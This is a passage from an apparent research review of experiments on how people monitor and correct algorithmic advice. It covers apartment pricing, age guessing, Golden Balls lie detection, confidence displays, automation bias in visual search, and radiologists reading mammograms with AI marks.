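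If people lack attention, a designer could show them less. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) mathematically analyses an algorithm that highlights a few features of each case for a person to consider, without giving a prediction. For apartment 12, a good choice would be the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. A central difficulty in the theory is how people interpret the selection, because the algorithm's choice of features is itself information. Someone who overlooks this may draw the wrong conclusion from the features they see.

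### Showing which features a model uses

A more limited kind of transparency has had better results. Tong and colleagues, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied cases in which a person knows something that the algorithm does not. Their participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. The researchers suspected that people combine the two by a shortcut, which they call naïve advice weighting:

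final prediction = w × algorithm's prediction + (1 − w) × own prediction

The weight w stays the same from one product to the next, whether or not the person has useful private information. Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units and a shop manager predicts 140. If the manager is right to expect 40 extra sales from a promotion that the algorithm has no data on, the best answer is 140. If the manager is only guessing and the algorithm is the better forecaster, the best answer is close to 100. A manager who always splits the difference predicts 120 both times, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

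Tong and colleagues found that people tended to use this shortcut, and that it increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, they told people which features the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This feature transparency reduced prediction error by 25%. People became better at choosing when to depart from the algorithm, presumably because they could tell which of the facts they knew the algorithm left out. In a third experiment, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards adjusting the algorithm's figure only for what they alone knew, which reduced error by 34%.

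This is compatible with the apartment experiments, though it may seem to contradict them, because the two kinds of transparency give the monitor different information. A list of features shows what the algorithm has no information about, and it is short enough for the monitor to compare with what he or she knows. Coefficients show how the algorithm weighs the information it has. To find an error with them, the monitor has to imagine a case in which those weights give a silly answer, which takes more thought and some knowledge of how such formulas fail.

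The errors also had different causes. The algorithm in the demand task erred because it lacked a fact, whereas the eight-feature apartment model had every fact that the participants had and still overpriced apartment 12. A list of that model's features would therefore not have revealed the problem. A list might have helped with the two-feature model, which did not use the number of bedrooms. But before starting, all participants with a model had to answer a question about how many features it used, so even the black-box groups had some of this information. The apartment experiments therefore measured what coefficients add for people who already know roughly what goes into the model, not whether knowing the inputs helps.

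Feature transparency does not always improve accuracy either. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) asked 664 people to predict house prices in Ames, Iowa, without naming the town. Everyone saw eight features of each house and a model's price. The researchers had withheld three of the features from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. This reduced its accuracy from 81% to 70% and left people plenty of room to improve on its prices. The researchers chose houses so that the missing features would have raised the model's price for half of them and lowered it for the other half, which prevented people from succeeding by always adjusting in the same direction.

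One group received no information about the three features the model lacked. A second group learned at the start what they were, and a third also saw them highlighted in yellow beside every house. All three groups beat the model, by an average of about $17,500 for the first, $15,600 for the second and $20,200 for the third. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

The reminders changed how people worked. Participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes online tended to disregard the model, and some justified this by pointing out that it was missing information. With a reminder beside every house, they relied more on a combination of the model's price and the three missing features. One described starting from the model's price, assuming it reflected average materials and one or two bathrooms, and adjusting up or down. This is close to the strategy that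 Tong and colleagues encouraged in their third experiment, but it did not measurably improve accuracy in this task.

Holstein and colleagues suggest that people may not have needed the prompts. There were only eight features, and during practice everyone saw the real prices of 12 houses, so they could find out for themselves that the model undervalued good materials. People in every group took the bathrooms and the materials rating into account. A monitor who faces dozens of features, or who rarely learns the outcomes, might benefit more from being told what is missing.

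The single prompt at the start made less experienced participants less accurate. They knew that the model lacked some features but had no reminder of which ones when they set a price. People can also know that a feature is missing without knowing how much it matters. Adding type of heating would have improved the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, since the other features already carried most of the same information, and 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type. Less experienced participants who had received a prompt still tried to use heating type during practice, and stopped only after seeing from the real prices that it did not help.

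## Hiding or delaying the machine's estimate

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two possible explanations for why seeing the model's workings made people worse at correcting its price for apartment 12, which had three bathrooms. The coefficients may have distracted people, or people may have anchored on an earlier guess. Both explanations depend on what people see and when, so changing the order of events can help separate them.

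### Pricing the apartments before meeting the model

For Experiment 3, the researchers recruited 1,000 new people and at first said nothing about a model. Participants practised on three apartments and then priced all twelve test apartments on their own, without knowing that they could change their prices later. The researchers then introduced the model, with its workings visible or concealed as before. Participants went through the twelve apartments again. For each one, they saw their own first price, then saw the model's price, and then gave a final price.

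With two prices from each person, the researchers could calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure in research on how people use advice:

weight of advice = |final price − first price| / |model's price − first price|

Suppose someone first prices an apartment at $0.9 million, sees the model's estimate of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million. They have moved $0.3 million of the $0.6 million between their first price and the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would have been 0 if they had kept their first price and 1 if they had adopted the model's. This is the weight w from the formula for naïve advice weighting, measured on a single case.

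Deviation, the measure in the first two experiments, doesn't show whether someone changed their mind because of the model or agreed with it all along, since either way their final price is close to the model's. The weight of advice does, but it is undefined when someone's first price equals the model's, so the researchers had to leave those cases out. It also doesn't register the direction of the change. Someone who reacts to the $1.5 million estimate by dropping from $0.9 million to $0.6 million scores 0.5 too, despite moving away from the model's price.

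People gave about the same weight to the simple, visible model as to the complex, hidden one. Labeling the hidden model's predictions "Human Expert" for another group made no significant difference either.

Surprisingly, people who saw the model's workings now corrected its price for apartment 12, an unusual apartment, about as well as people who did not (p = 0.85). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call this an improvement on the first two experiments, but they are comparing separate experiments and report no statistical test of the improvement. Experiment 3 also had fewer practice apartments and lower pay, and nobody had to guess the model's output. The researchers suggest that professionals make their own prediction before seeing a model's, which is reasonable, but they say the idea still needs testing.

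Hiding the model's estimate does not guarantee an independent judgement. In a pilot for this experiment, people priced one apartment, saw the model's price for it, revised their own and moved on to the next. Those who could see the two-feature formula soon gave first prices that were closer to the model's, before they had seen its estimate for that apartment. They had probably learned the coefficients and begun to use them. Similarly, a reviewer who has worked with a system for months may make the same mistakes as the system even when its answer is hidden.

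### Removing the earlier guess

In Experiment 3, the earlier number on people's screens was their own first price, instead of a guess at the model's output as before. They had set that price before seeing the model, so it could not reflect the model's formula. Anchoring could therefore explain why showing the model's workings did harm in the first two experiments but not in the third. Distraction could explain it equally well, because everyone in Experiment 3 had already looked at each apartment without coefficients to distract them.

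In Experiment 4, 800 new participants saw the two-feature model's price without first guessing it or giving a price of their own, so they had no earlier number to anchor on. They then rated their confidence in the model's price and gave their own. If anchoring on an earlier guess had been the only problem, showing the model's workings should have done no harm.

Again, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price for apartment 12 than people who didn't. They also stayed closer on a new made-up apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in only 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million. Judging from the test statistics, the difference was a little over a third of a standard deviation for each apartment. The model's price could still act as an anchor, but it was the same for both groups.

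Half of the participants also saw a red message above each of the two odd apartments, saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account. These participants priced the apartments further below the model's estimates than the others did. Among them, seeing the model's workings made no difference on apartment 12 (p = 0.996) and no significant difference on the smaller one (p = 0.10). The distraction account predicts this, since coefficients are unlikely to make people overlook something that a message has just pointed out.

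Besides directing attention, however, the message hinted that the model had not taken the oddity into account, which could make people readier to object regardless of what they had noticed. It never appeared above an ordinary apartment, so the experiment cannot show whether people weighed the warning or just marked down any apartment that carried one. A designer would also need a way to find the odd cases. The researchers suggest training a second model to do this, but that model would have its own misses and false alarms.

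### Seeing the estimate late

None of the apartment experiments randomly assigned people to see the estimate early or late. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, made this comparison with a different task. They asked 1,058 people on Mechanical Turk to guess people's ages from photographs, and promised the best performers double pay. Some participants had no help, and others saw the age a neural network predicted. A third group guessed before seeing the prediction, then gave a final guess. Each group had about 80 people.

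People without help were wrong by 10.0 years on average, compared with 8.4 years for those who saw the prediction straight away and 8.5 for those who saw it late. The network's average error was 8.5 years. The prediction clearly helped, but the timing made no detectable difference to people's accuracy.

Such averages could hide a benefit in the cases that matter most to a monitor, where the person would do well and the machine is badly wrong, so Chu and colleagues split the guesses by whether the person and the network had each done better or worse than average. Compared with having no help, an immediate prediction added 1.1 years to the error when the person did well and the network badly, and a delayed one added 0.8. When the person did badly and the network well, an immediate prediction removed 2.3 years and a delayed one 2.9. Both comparisons slightly favour the delay, but the margins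 of error overlap heavily. The split also seems to use people's final guesses, which the display may have changed, so it is weak evidence either way.

These figures measure accuracy, and two groups can be equally accurate while using the network quite differently. Chu and colleagues collected a first and a final guess from everyone in the delayed group, so they could have calculated a weight of advice, but they report only that group's errors. The best evidence about strategy is what people wrote afterwards. Among the 75 most accurate guessers, 28% of answers described taking the prediction as a starting point, and 22% described making a guess first and then adjusting it. Some people apparently look at the photograph first even when the prediction is already there, which might partly explain why an enforced delay changed so little.

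Another group never saw a prediction. The researchers studied which parts of a face most influenced the network and advised this group to look at the area around the eyes and at lines anywhere on the face, then at the mouth and nose. After adjustment for differences between people and photographs, the advice reduced the average error by 1.2 years, while showing the prediction immediately reduced it by 1.8 years. The advice did no measurable harm where the person did well and the network badly, presumably because people had no wrong number to follow. It is a crude version of the feature highlighting that Guo and Spiess analysed mathematically.

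### Flags before and after a video

Delaying the machine's estimate made a large difference to lie detection in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025). The study used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants play for an average prize of over £13,000. Each secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, they share the money; if only one steals, that person takes it all; if both steal, neither gets anything. They talk before choosing and almost always promise to split, but 46% of them steal.

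In a first experiment, people watching these conversations predicted the contestant's choice correctly 53.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. An algorithm that used facial expressions, voice, words, age and the size of the prize was right 65.6% of the time. In the second experiment, 597 people each watched the same 20 clips. Some of them saw flags on four clips. Two flags marked contestants the algorithm had rated very likely to steal, and two marked contestants it had rated very unlikely to. Three of the four flags were correct, but the researchers did not tell participants how accurate the algorithm was. One group saw each flag before the clip, and another saw it afterwards, just before predicting.

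| | No flags | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of stealing, "very low" clips | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
| Predicted chance of stealing, "very high" clips | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Correct predictions, "very low" clips | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Correct predictions, "very high" clips | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |
| Correct predictions, clips without a flag | 55.0% | 58.1% | 55.6% |

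The top two rows show how much people relied on the flags. Without flags, people's predictions for the two kinds of clip differed by about 6 percentage points. Showing a flag before the clip widened the gap to 38 points, while showing it afterwards widened it to only 16. People's own accounts fit these figures. When the flag came first, 71% said they had followed the algorithm or combined it with their own view. When it came second, only 35% said so, and 40% said they had relied on their own view alone. This is much better evidence that people changed strategy than anything in the age-guessing study.

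The early flags also raised accuracy, although the group that saw them did about three points better even on clips without a flag, probably by chance. When flags are right three times out of four and people are right about half the time, anyone who follows the flags more closely will do better overall but will also accept more of the wrong ones. The gain therefore does not show that people became better at catching the algorithm's mistakes. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's main results combine right and wrong flags, so they cannot show how often people rejected a wrong one.

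Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that the order matters because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A viewer who has read that a contestant will probably steal may notice a nervous glance, whereas a viewer who has already formed an opinion judges the flag against that opinion. They also considered whether people who saw the flag first had stopped watching carefully. Both groups spent about the same time on the clips (36.5 and 38.2 seconds), which counts against that explanation, though time on a page is a poor measure of attention.

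A delay sharply reduced reliance here but not among the age-guessers, and the two groups differed in too many ways to attribute this to any single difference. The age-guessers had been told how well the network performed and had a prediction for every photograph. The viewers had only an occasional flag and did not know how accurate it was.

A delay should make monitors rely more on their own judgement. This helps if the machine makes errors a person would notice, as with apartment 12, but hurts if the machine is usually more accurate than the person, as it was with the contestants. In signal detection terms, a late flag seems to lower the criterion, so people need less reason to overrule the machine. Working alone first might also raise sensitivity by making people look properly at the case. Experiment 3 of the apartment study provides weak evidence for this, but no experiment here has isolated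 the effect.

### Seeing or feeling a controller's commands

Designers can also hide or display the commands a machine gives. Someone who steers a vehicle knows what commands they are giving, but someone who supervises an automatic controller usually sees only the result. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (*Embodied Supervision*, 2024) asked whether supervisors would do better if they could also see or feel the commands.

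In their experiment, an operator used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. The supervisor saw the cursor and three moving targets, and had to say which one the operator was following. The position of the joystick set the speed of the cursor, so the operator had to push it further when the cursor was further from the target. If r is the position of the target, y the position of the cursor, u the position of the joystick and K the strength of the operator's response, then roughly

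u = K × (r − y), and therefore r = y + u/K

A supervisor who knows the joystick's position, u, can work out where the target is without waiting for the cursor to reach it. Gilbert and colleagues simulated this with a realistic reaction delay and found that using the joystick's position reduced the error in locating the target by about 30%.

Ten people then tried the task in three ways. They identified the right target 86.6% of the time when they had no access to the joystick's movements, 84.7% when they could see a linked joystick move, and 88.3% when they rested a hand on it. Only the difference between seeing and feeling was statistically significant, so the study does not show that either is better than hiding the movements. The operator followed the target less closely when the two joysticks were linked, which made the task harder for people who saw or felt the movements.

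Participants said they had either ignored the visible joystick or found it distracting, and that feeling it made them more confident. These comments are the only direct evidence of their strategies, but they resemble the distraction account of the apartment experiments, in that correct and relevant information competed for visual attention with what people were supposed to watch. Touch may avoid that competition. The study was small, though, and it tested whether people could tell what a controller was doing, not whether they could tell that it had gone wrong. The controller was also a person standing in for a machine, whom Gilbert and colleagues plan to replace with a motor.

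### Confidence as a cue

Instead of hiding an estimate, a designer can show it with a confidence figure, such as the probability that it is right. This can help the person monitoring the system decide which outputs to check more closely, but only if the figure tends to be lower when the machine is wrong.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether short written accounts, such as a description of a car accident, were true. Each account came with a verdict that the researchers had made up and attributed to a lie-detecting AI. They told some participants that the AI was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and chose the verdicts to match. The verdicts and the participants' answers used the same scale, from −50 (confident that the account was a lie) to +50 (confident that it was true).

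Loconte and colleagues found that people moved further from the accurate AI's verdict as its confidence rose, especially when it predicted a lie. They had expected the opposite. People helped by the accurate AI were also less accurate than the AI alone, with an area under the curve of 0.76 against 0.90. This measure is the chance that a true account receives a higher rating than a false one. With the inaccurate AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, which is not a significant difference.

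The loss of accuracy is clear, but the evidence that people distrusted confident verdicts is weaker, because an extreme verdict leaves more room to disagree. Someone who halves every verdict will end up 22 points from −44 but only 2 points from −4, despite giving the AI the same weight both times. Someone who tends to believe people, and so rates most accounts as mildly truthful, will also end up further from −44 than from +44. Participants gave no judgement before seeing the verdict, so nobody can calculate their weight of advice to check whether they discounted confident verdicts more.

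The researchers also assigned the confidence figures at random, so a verdict of −44 was no more likely to be right than one of −4. Participants would have done best with the 89% accurate AI by accepting every verdict and ignoring its confidence, but they had no way of knowing this. The experiment tests how people react to a confidence figure, but not whether an informative one would help them.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used probabilities from real models. The researchers gave university students ten hard problems each, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four, and paid them for every correct answer. One experiment used visual puzzles, in which people choose the picture that completes a pattern, and another used logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some students saw only the AI's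 answer, some also saw its probability for every option, and others saw a written explanation by the AI. Each group had 20 students.

The study reported separately how often students followed the AI when it was right and how often they recovered when it was wrong. Recovery meant rejecting the AI's answer and choosing the correct one, so it measured correction as well as detection. A student who rejected a wrong answer to a visual puzzle still had seven others to choose from.

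| | Followed the AI when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, with explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Logic questions, with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Logic questions, with explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the visual puzzles, students shown probabilities recovered from more than twice as many errors as those shown explanations, but the differences between the groups were not quite significant (p = 0.055). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups that had the AI's help.

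On the logic questions, probabilities made students 7.5 points less likely to follow the AI when it was right and 7.5 points more likely to recover when it was wrong. That looks like a lower criterion with no gain in sensitivity, and accuracy stayed about the same, at 47.0% with probabilities and 48.5% without. The groups were so small that even the 7.5-point shifts could be chance. Cohen and colleagues plausibly suggest that the probabilities didn't help because the AI often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer on these questions, whereas on the visual puzzles it tended to spread its probabilities across several options.

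Explanations worked much better on the logic questions, where they raised both rates and brought accuracy to 72.5%. The paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one is probably a misprint, but the gap in accuracy is large.

To check whether students made full use of the probabilities, the researchers applied a mechanical rule to the responses from the visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, which suggests that the students overlooked useful information in the probabilities. The whole gain would have come from accepting more of the AI's right answers, while recovery from its wrong ones would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%. The researchers calculated these results afterwards from existing responses, so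 they are a benchmark and not a test of a working system.

People also use their own confidence to decide whether to accept a machine's answer. In a smaller experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 students answer each visual puzzle alone and then see the AI's answer. When the two differed, students who had been least confident switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident. This shortcut is sensible if people know when they are right, but it is a poor one for the people trying to detect lies in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's first experiment, whose beliefs about their own accuracy had no correlation with how well they had done.

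### Whether following the advice was a mistake

In many of these experiments, following a wrong estimate counts against participants. But if people have good reason to think a machine is accurate, it is sensible to follow it, even though the machine will sometimes be wrong. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) makes this objection to two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in which the researchers deliberately overstated the machine's accuracy.

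Collins describes experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants predicted whether students would pass a class, with advice from a statistical model. The researchers told participants that the model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched this figure. In the first experiment's main test, the model was right only 58% of the time, because the researchers had reversed eight of its 36 predictions. Participants given 25 seconds per case rejected more of the reversed predictions than participants given 10 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues took this as a sign that time reduces anchoring. Collins replies that the effect was barely significant, and that disagreement alone cannot show anchoring. People may have started from the model's answer and adjusted, or they may have accepted it unless they saw a clear reason not to.

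In the second experiment, the model was about 60% accurate, but participants were again told it was 85% accurate. On the cases the model got wrong, people who worked alone did better than those who saw its advice, and Rastogi and colleagues interpreted this as harm from anchoring. Collins points out that this result was almost inevitable, because people who saw the advice would have had to ignore it completely to match those who didn't, and nobody should ignore advice they believe is 85% accurate.

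A calculation supports Collins. Suppose a participant would be right 60% of the time alone, the question has two possible answers, and the person and the model err independently. If the model were 85% accurate, it would be right and the person wrong in 0.85 × 0.40 = 34% of cases, and the person would be right and the model wrong in 0.15 × 0.60 = 9%. The model would therefore be right in 79% of their disagreements, so the best policy would be to defer to it. At its true accuracy of 60%, it would be right in only half of them. A participant who deferred would then gain nothing, but the reason would be the inaccurate figure they had been given. Participants did gain from the advice when the model was right, and overall accuracy was much the same in every group.

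Collins also noticed that whatever made people reject more of the wrong advice made them reject more of the right advice too, as in the logic questions with probabilities. An experimenter who reports only the rejections of wrong advice will mistake a greater readiness to reject any advice (a lower criterion) for better error detection.

Researchers can mislead people about accuracy without meaning to. In the experiment with 27 students, Cohen and colleagues told the students that the AI was about 76% accurate. This was a rough summary of the two models that supplied the answers. One had scored 87.9% on its test problems, and the other had solved 10 of 16, or 62.5%. A student who applied the 76% figure to both would have trusted the weaker model too much and the stronger one too little.

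The objection also weakens one result from the apartment study. People without the model came closest to the price of apartment 11, but the others had seen during practice that the model was usually a good guide, and people who rely on such a model will do somewhat worse when it makes a rare large error. Collins argues that people more often rely too little on a good model than too much, and the results from Loconte and colleagues fit this. Their participants followed the AI more closely when they believed it was more accurate, as they should. Even so, they would have done far better by copying the 89% accurate AI every time, and the stated accuracy in that experiment was true.

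However, a model's reputation for accuracy justifies deferring to it only until there is stronger evidence against its estimate. In Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, participants could see how many hours each student studied, which the model could not take into account. Whether participants were wrong to follow the model depends on how useful that information was, which cannot be determined from how often they followed bad advice.

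The objection is even weaker against comparisons in which everyone had the same information about the machine's accuracy. The people who saw the apartment model's coefficients and those who did not had practised on the same apartments and seen the same true prices, so the model's record cannot explain why one group corrected it less. A flag on a *Golden Balls* clip is equally informative before and after the clip, and both groups of viewers rated the flags as about equally accurate. Viewers who were only weighing the evidence would have given the flag the same weight either way, but those who saw it after the clip gave it too little.

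## Looking for faults and targets the machine has missed

Each *Golden Balls* clip showed one contestant, so viewers knew where to look whether or not they saw a flag. Many monitors have to search for their target, such as a tumour in a scan or a weapon in an X-rayed suitcase, and software can help by marking places that look suspicious. Monitors tend to check these marks and pay less attention to everything else. This shortcut works well for catching the machine's false alarms, which are marked, but not its misses, which are unmarked.

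### Misses and false alarms

*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 96 people monitored three automated displays at once. The automation was right 70% of the time on one display, 85% on another and 95% on the third. People failed to detect machine misses about 2.5 times as often as machine false alarms, and they detected failures less well when their workload was high. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention roughly equally among the displays throughout, although the worst display failed six times as often as the best. Foroughi and colleagues take this as a sign that people trust or distrust a system as a whole instead of judging each part separately.

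People might overlook things the machine missed because they are reassured when it flags nothing, or because those things are hard to find anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers need to know how well people search without a machine. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five online experiments that include this comparison. Each picture showed ten grey letters on a cloudy background, and people had to decide whether one of them was a perfect T, among similar letters with off-centre crossbars. In the first experiment, 37 people searched without help and found about 74% of the Ts.

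In the other experiments, a blue box marked the letter that a machine-learning algorithm had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves and told participants that the boxes might not always be right. The second experiment, with 208 people, varied how often the boxes were right, from 50% to 95% of pictures. Even boxes that were right only half the time seemed to help. With these boxes, people classified 87% of pictures correctly, compared with 80% in the first experiment. The third experiment, with 587 people, also varied the kind of error.

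| Errors that people caught | Machine right 70% of the time | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, second experiment | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Misses, second experiment | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| False alarms, third experiment (no other errors) | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| Misses, third experiment (no other errors) | 48% | 43% | 37% |

Both explanations seem to be right. The Ts were hard to find even without a machine, and people found fewer still when the machine had left them unmarked. The second experiment may understate the harm, because it admitted only workers with a record of good performance and the first did not. The third had no such requirement and probably overstates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who classified fewer than 60% of pictures correctly, which removed careless people from the first experiment. But in the third, someone who just copied the boxes would score at least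 70% and would not be excluded.

Response times suggest that people accepted false alarms and overlooked misses for different reasons. People who wrongly accepted a false alarm answered faster than when they rejected one, so they had probably not examined the letter in the box. With misses, right and wrong answers took about equally long, so people had probably searched and failed. The averages for false alarms also conceal large differences between people. Most people caught all or nearly all of them, but in the groups that saw only false alarms, some accepted almost every one. Out of roughly 30 people in each group, five did so when the machine was right 70% of the time and eleven when it was right 90% of the time.

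Easy errors may help people stay alert to difficult ones. When the machine was right 90% of the time, people caught 89% of its false alarms if these made up two-thirds of its errors, but only 50% if they made up one-third. They also caught more of the misses when false alarms made up the larger share (44% against 26%), though the effect of the mix of errors on catching misses was not quite significant (p = 0.08).

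In their fourth experiment, Matzen and colleagues told some participants that correctly identifying the pictures without a T was the most important part of the task. These people spent longer on such pictures and caught between 36% and 51% of the Ts the machine had missed, depending on its accuracy. People told that all pictures mattered caught between 20% and 30%. People could therefore find some of the unmarked Ts by looking for longer.

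### Marks in the wrong place

An inspection system can also give the right verdict but highlight the wrong spot. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested this with photographs of a chocolate mould holding 81 bars. Participants read a simulated AI's verdict, faulty or okay, then had up to five seconds to decide for themselves whether any bar had a small defect. In one block of trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The system was fully correct on 70% of trials.

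Thirty people took part in each of two experiments. The second used only the hardest defect, a fracture, and produced these error rates:

| | Verdict only | Verdict and box |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present, box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault present, box on an intact bar | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault present, machine miss | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, machine right | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| No fault, machine false alarm | 9.5% | 6.7% |

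Across all trials, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average decision time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. They did significant harm only when they marked an intact bar while the fault was elsewhere. On those trials, people spent 1.6 seconds looking at the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds without a box, and their eyes landed on the fault in 54% of trials instead of 75%. This 21-point drop is close to the 25-point rise in errors, so most of the extra errors probably occurred because people never looked at the fault, rather than because they looked at it and didn't recognise it.

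The machine had correctly classified those moulds as faulty, so anyone who simply agreed with it would have made no errors. Instead, people looked inside the machine's box, found nothing wrong there and overruled the verdict. They had still relied on the machine for where to look. In the first experiment, which used easier defects, errors rose less, from 17% to 27%.

Müller and colleagues point out that a misplaced box was no worse than a miss, since people in the block with boxes overlooked about half of the faults in either case. Misplaced boxes look more harmful when compared with the block without boxes because people there had been correctly warned that the mould was faulty, which itself helped them. Without boxes, people overlooked 43% of faults after reading that the chocolate was okay and 29% to 33% after reading that it was faulty. Two-thirds of the moulds contained a fault, much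 more than in most factories, so people had more reason to keep searching than a real inspector would.

False alarms did little harm in the chocolate study because an intact bar is easy to recognise. They are much more dangerous when the marked object closely resembles the target. In Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, 56 psychology students wore an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on the real room. They spent five seconds studying a picture of an object made of coloured toy blocks, then looked for the object among 48 similar ones. They searched without help and with three kinds of cue: an arrow that pointed to the object, a small map that marked its position, and an icon that kept its picture in view.

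For half of the students, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials. On those trials, a look-alike replaced the target. The arrow and the map led to the look-alike, and the correct response was to report that the target was not there.

The arrow shortened the average search by about ten seconds and the map by about four, while the icon slowed people down but made them more accurate. When the cues were wrong, the two that gave a location did the most damage. Warden and colleagues put the error rate at about 92% for the arrow and the map and about 60% for the icon. (Their accuracy figure of 13% for the arrow implies 87%.)

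Some of those errors would have happened anyway, since people confuse similar objects without any help from a machine. To estimate how many, the researchers used the error rate without a cue, which was about 30%. They concluded that half of the icon's 60% was ordinary search failure and half was automation bias, and that automation bias explained most of the 92%. It is slightly more exact to suppose that people follow the cue blindly on a share b of trials and make ordinary errors on the rest:

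error rate = b + (1 − b) × 0.30

This gives a b of about 0.89 for the arrow and the map and 0.43 for the icon.

Both methods probably overestimate how often people followed the cue blindly. The 30% is an average over trials in which the target was usually in the room, whereas a wrong cue always came with a convincing look-alike and no target. People without a cue might have chosen the look-alike much more than 30% of the time. The students also took longer when the cue was wrong, even with the arrow, so some may have had doubts. The icon still showed the true target, so people could compare it directly with the look-alike, while users of the arrow or map had to rely on memory. The results may therefore reflect the value of keeping the evidence in view more than the danger of arrows.

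### Radiologists and AI marks

Recent eye-tracking studies have found that radiologists also concentrate on marked regions. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, with and without an AI that scored suspicious regions. With the AI, the area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The radiologists spent longer looking at the cancers (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%). Total reading time did not change significantly. Gommers and colleagues describe this as a more efficient search, which is fair as long as the AI has marked the cancer.

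Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. Ten experienced readers from Britain's national breast screening programme read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI. The median reader caught 71% of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed when reading alone, but only 39% when reading with it. For the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the median reader correctly cleared 21% alone and 39% with the AI, so the false alarms apparently did no harm.

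However, readers called fewer cases suspicious in both groups, so they may have become more reluctant to recall women in general. Everyone also read the cases without the AI first, so anything else that changed between the two rounds could have contributed. But the drop was larger for the cancers that the AI had missed (32 points against 18), as one would expect if the lack of a mark reassured readers. Readers made slightly fewer fixations on those cases, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. This small difference is unlikely to explain the whole drop, and some readers may have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark.

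False alarms can mislead people who cannot judge the marked spot for themselves. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Some of the AI's false marks were on normal variations in the vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked cases as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without the AI.

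Radiologists also don't always defer to AI more than to people. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI.

If misses do more harm than false alarms, developers could set their software to mark more places, but readers would then take longer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study of ten readers, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. The researchers therefore recommend reducing the AI's misses without adding marks.

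Setting a detector to miss fewer targets but give more false alarms can also fail to improve people's detection. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 people to find mines in sonar images with the help of a detector. On one setting, the detector made 11 misses and 6 false alarms per 100 images, and on the other, 5 misses and 12 false alarms. Its sensitivity was the same on both. People were right 81% of the time with the first setting and 82% with the second, compared with 84% when they worked without the detector after some practice. Their sensitivity was significantly lower with the second setting than without the detector. A box around a mine-like rock shows people where to look, but they still have to tell the rock from a mine.

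### How often an ideal monitor would look

A person monitoring an automated system can be called complacent only against a standard for how much they should have looked, so the definition in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* refers to a "normative rate" of monitoring. Müller and colleagues make the same point about their own participants, and question whether finding one bad chocolate bar among several hundred is worth a great deal of effort.

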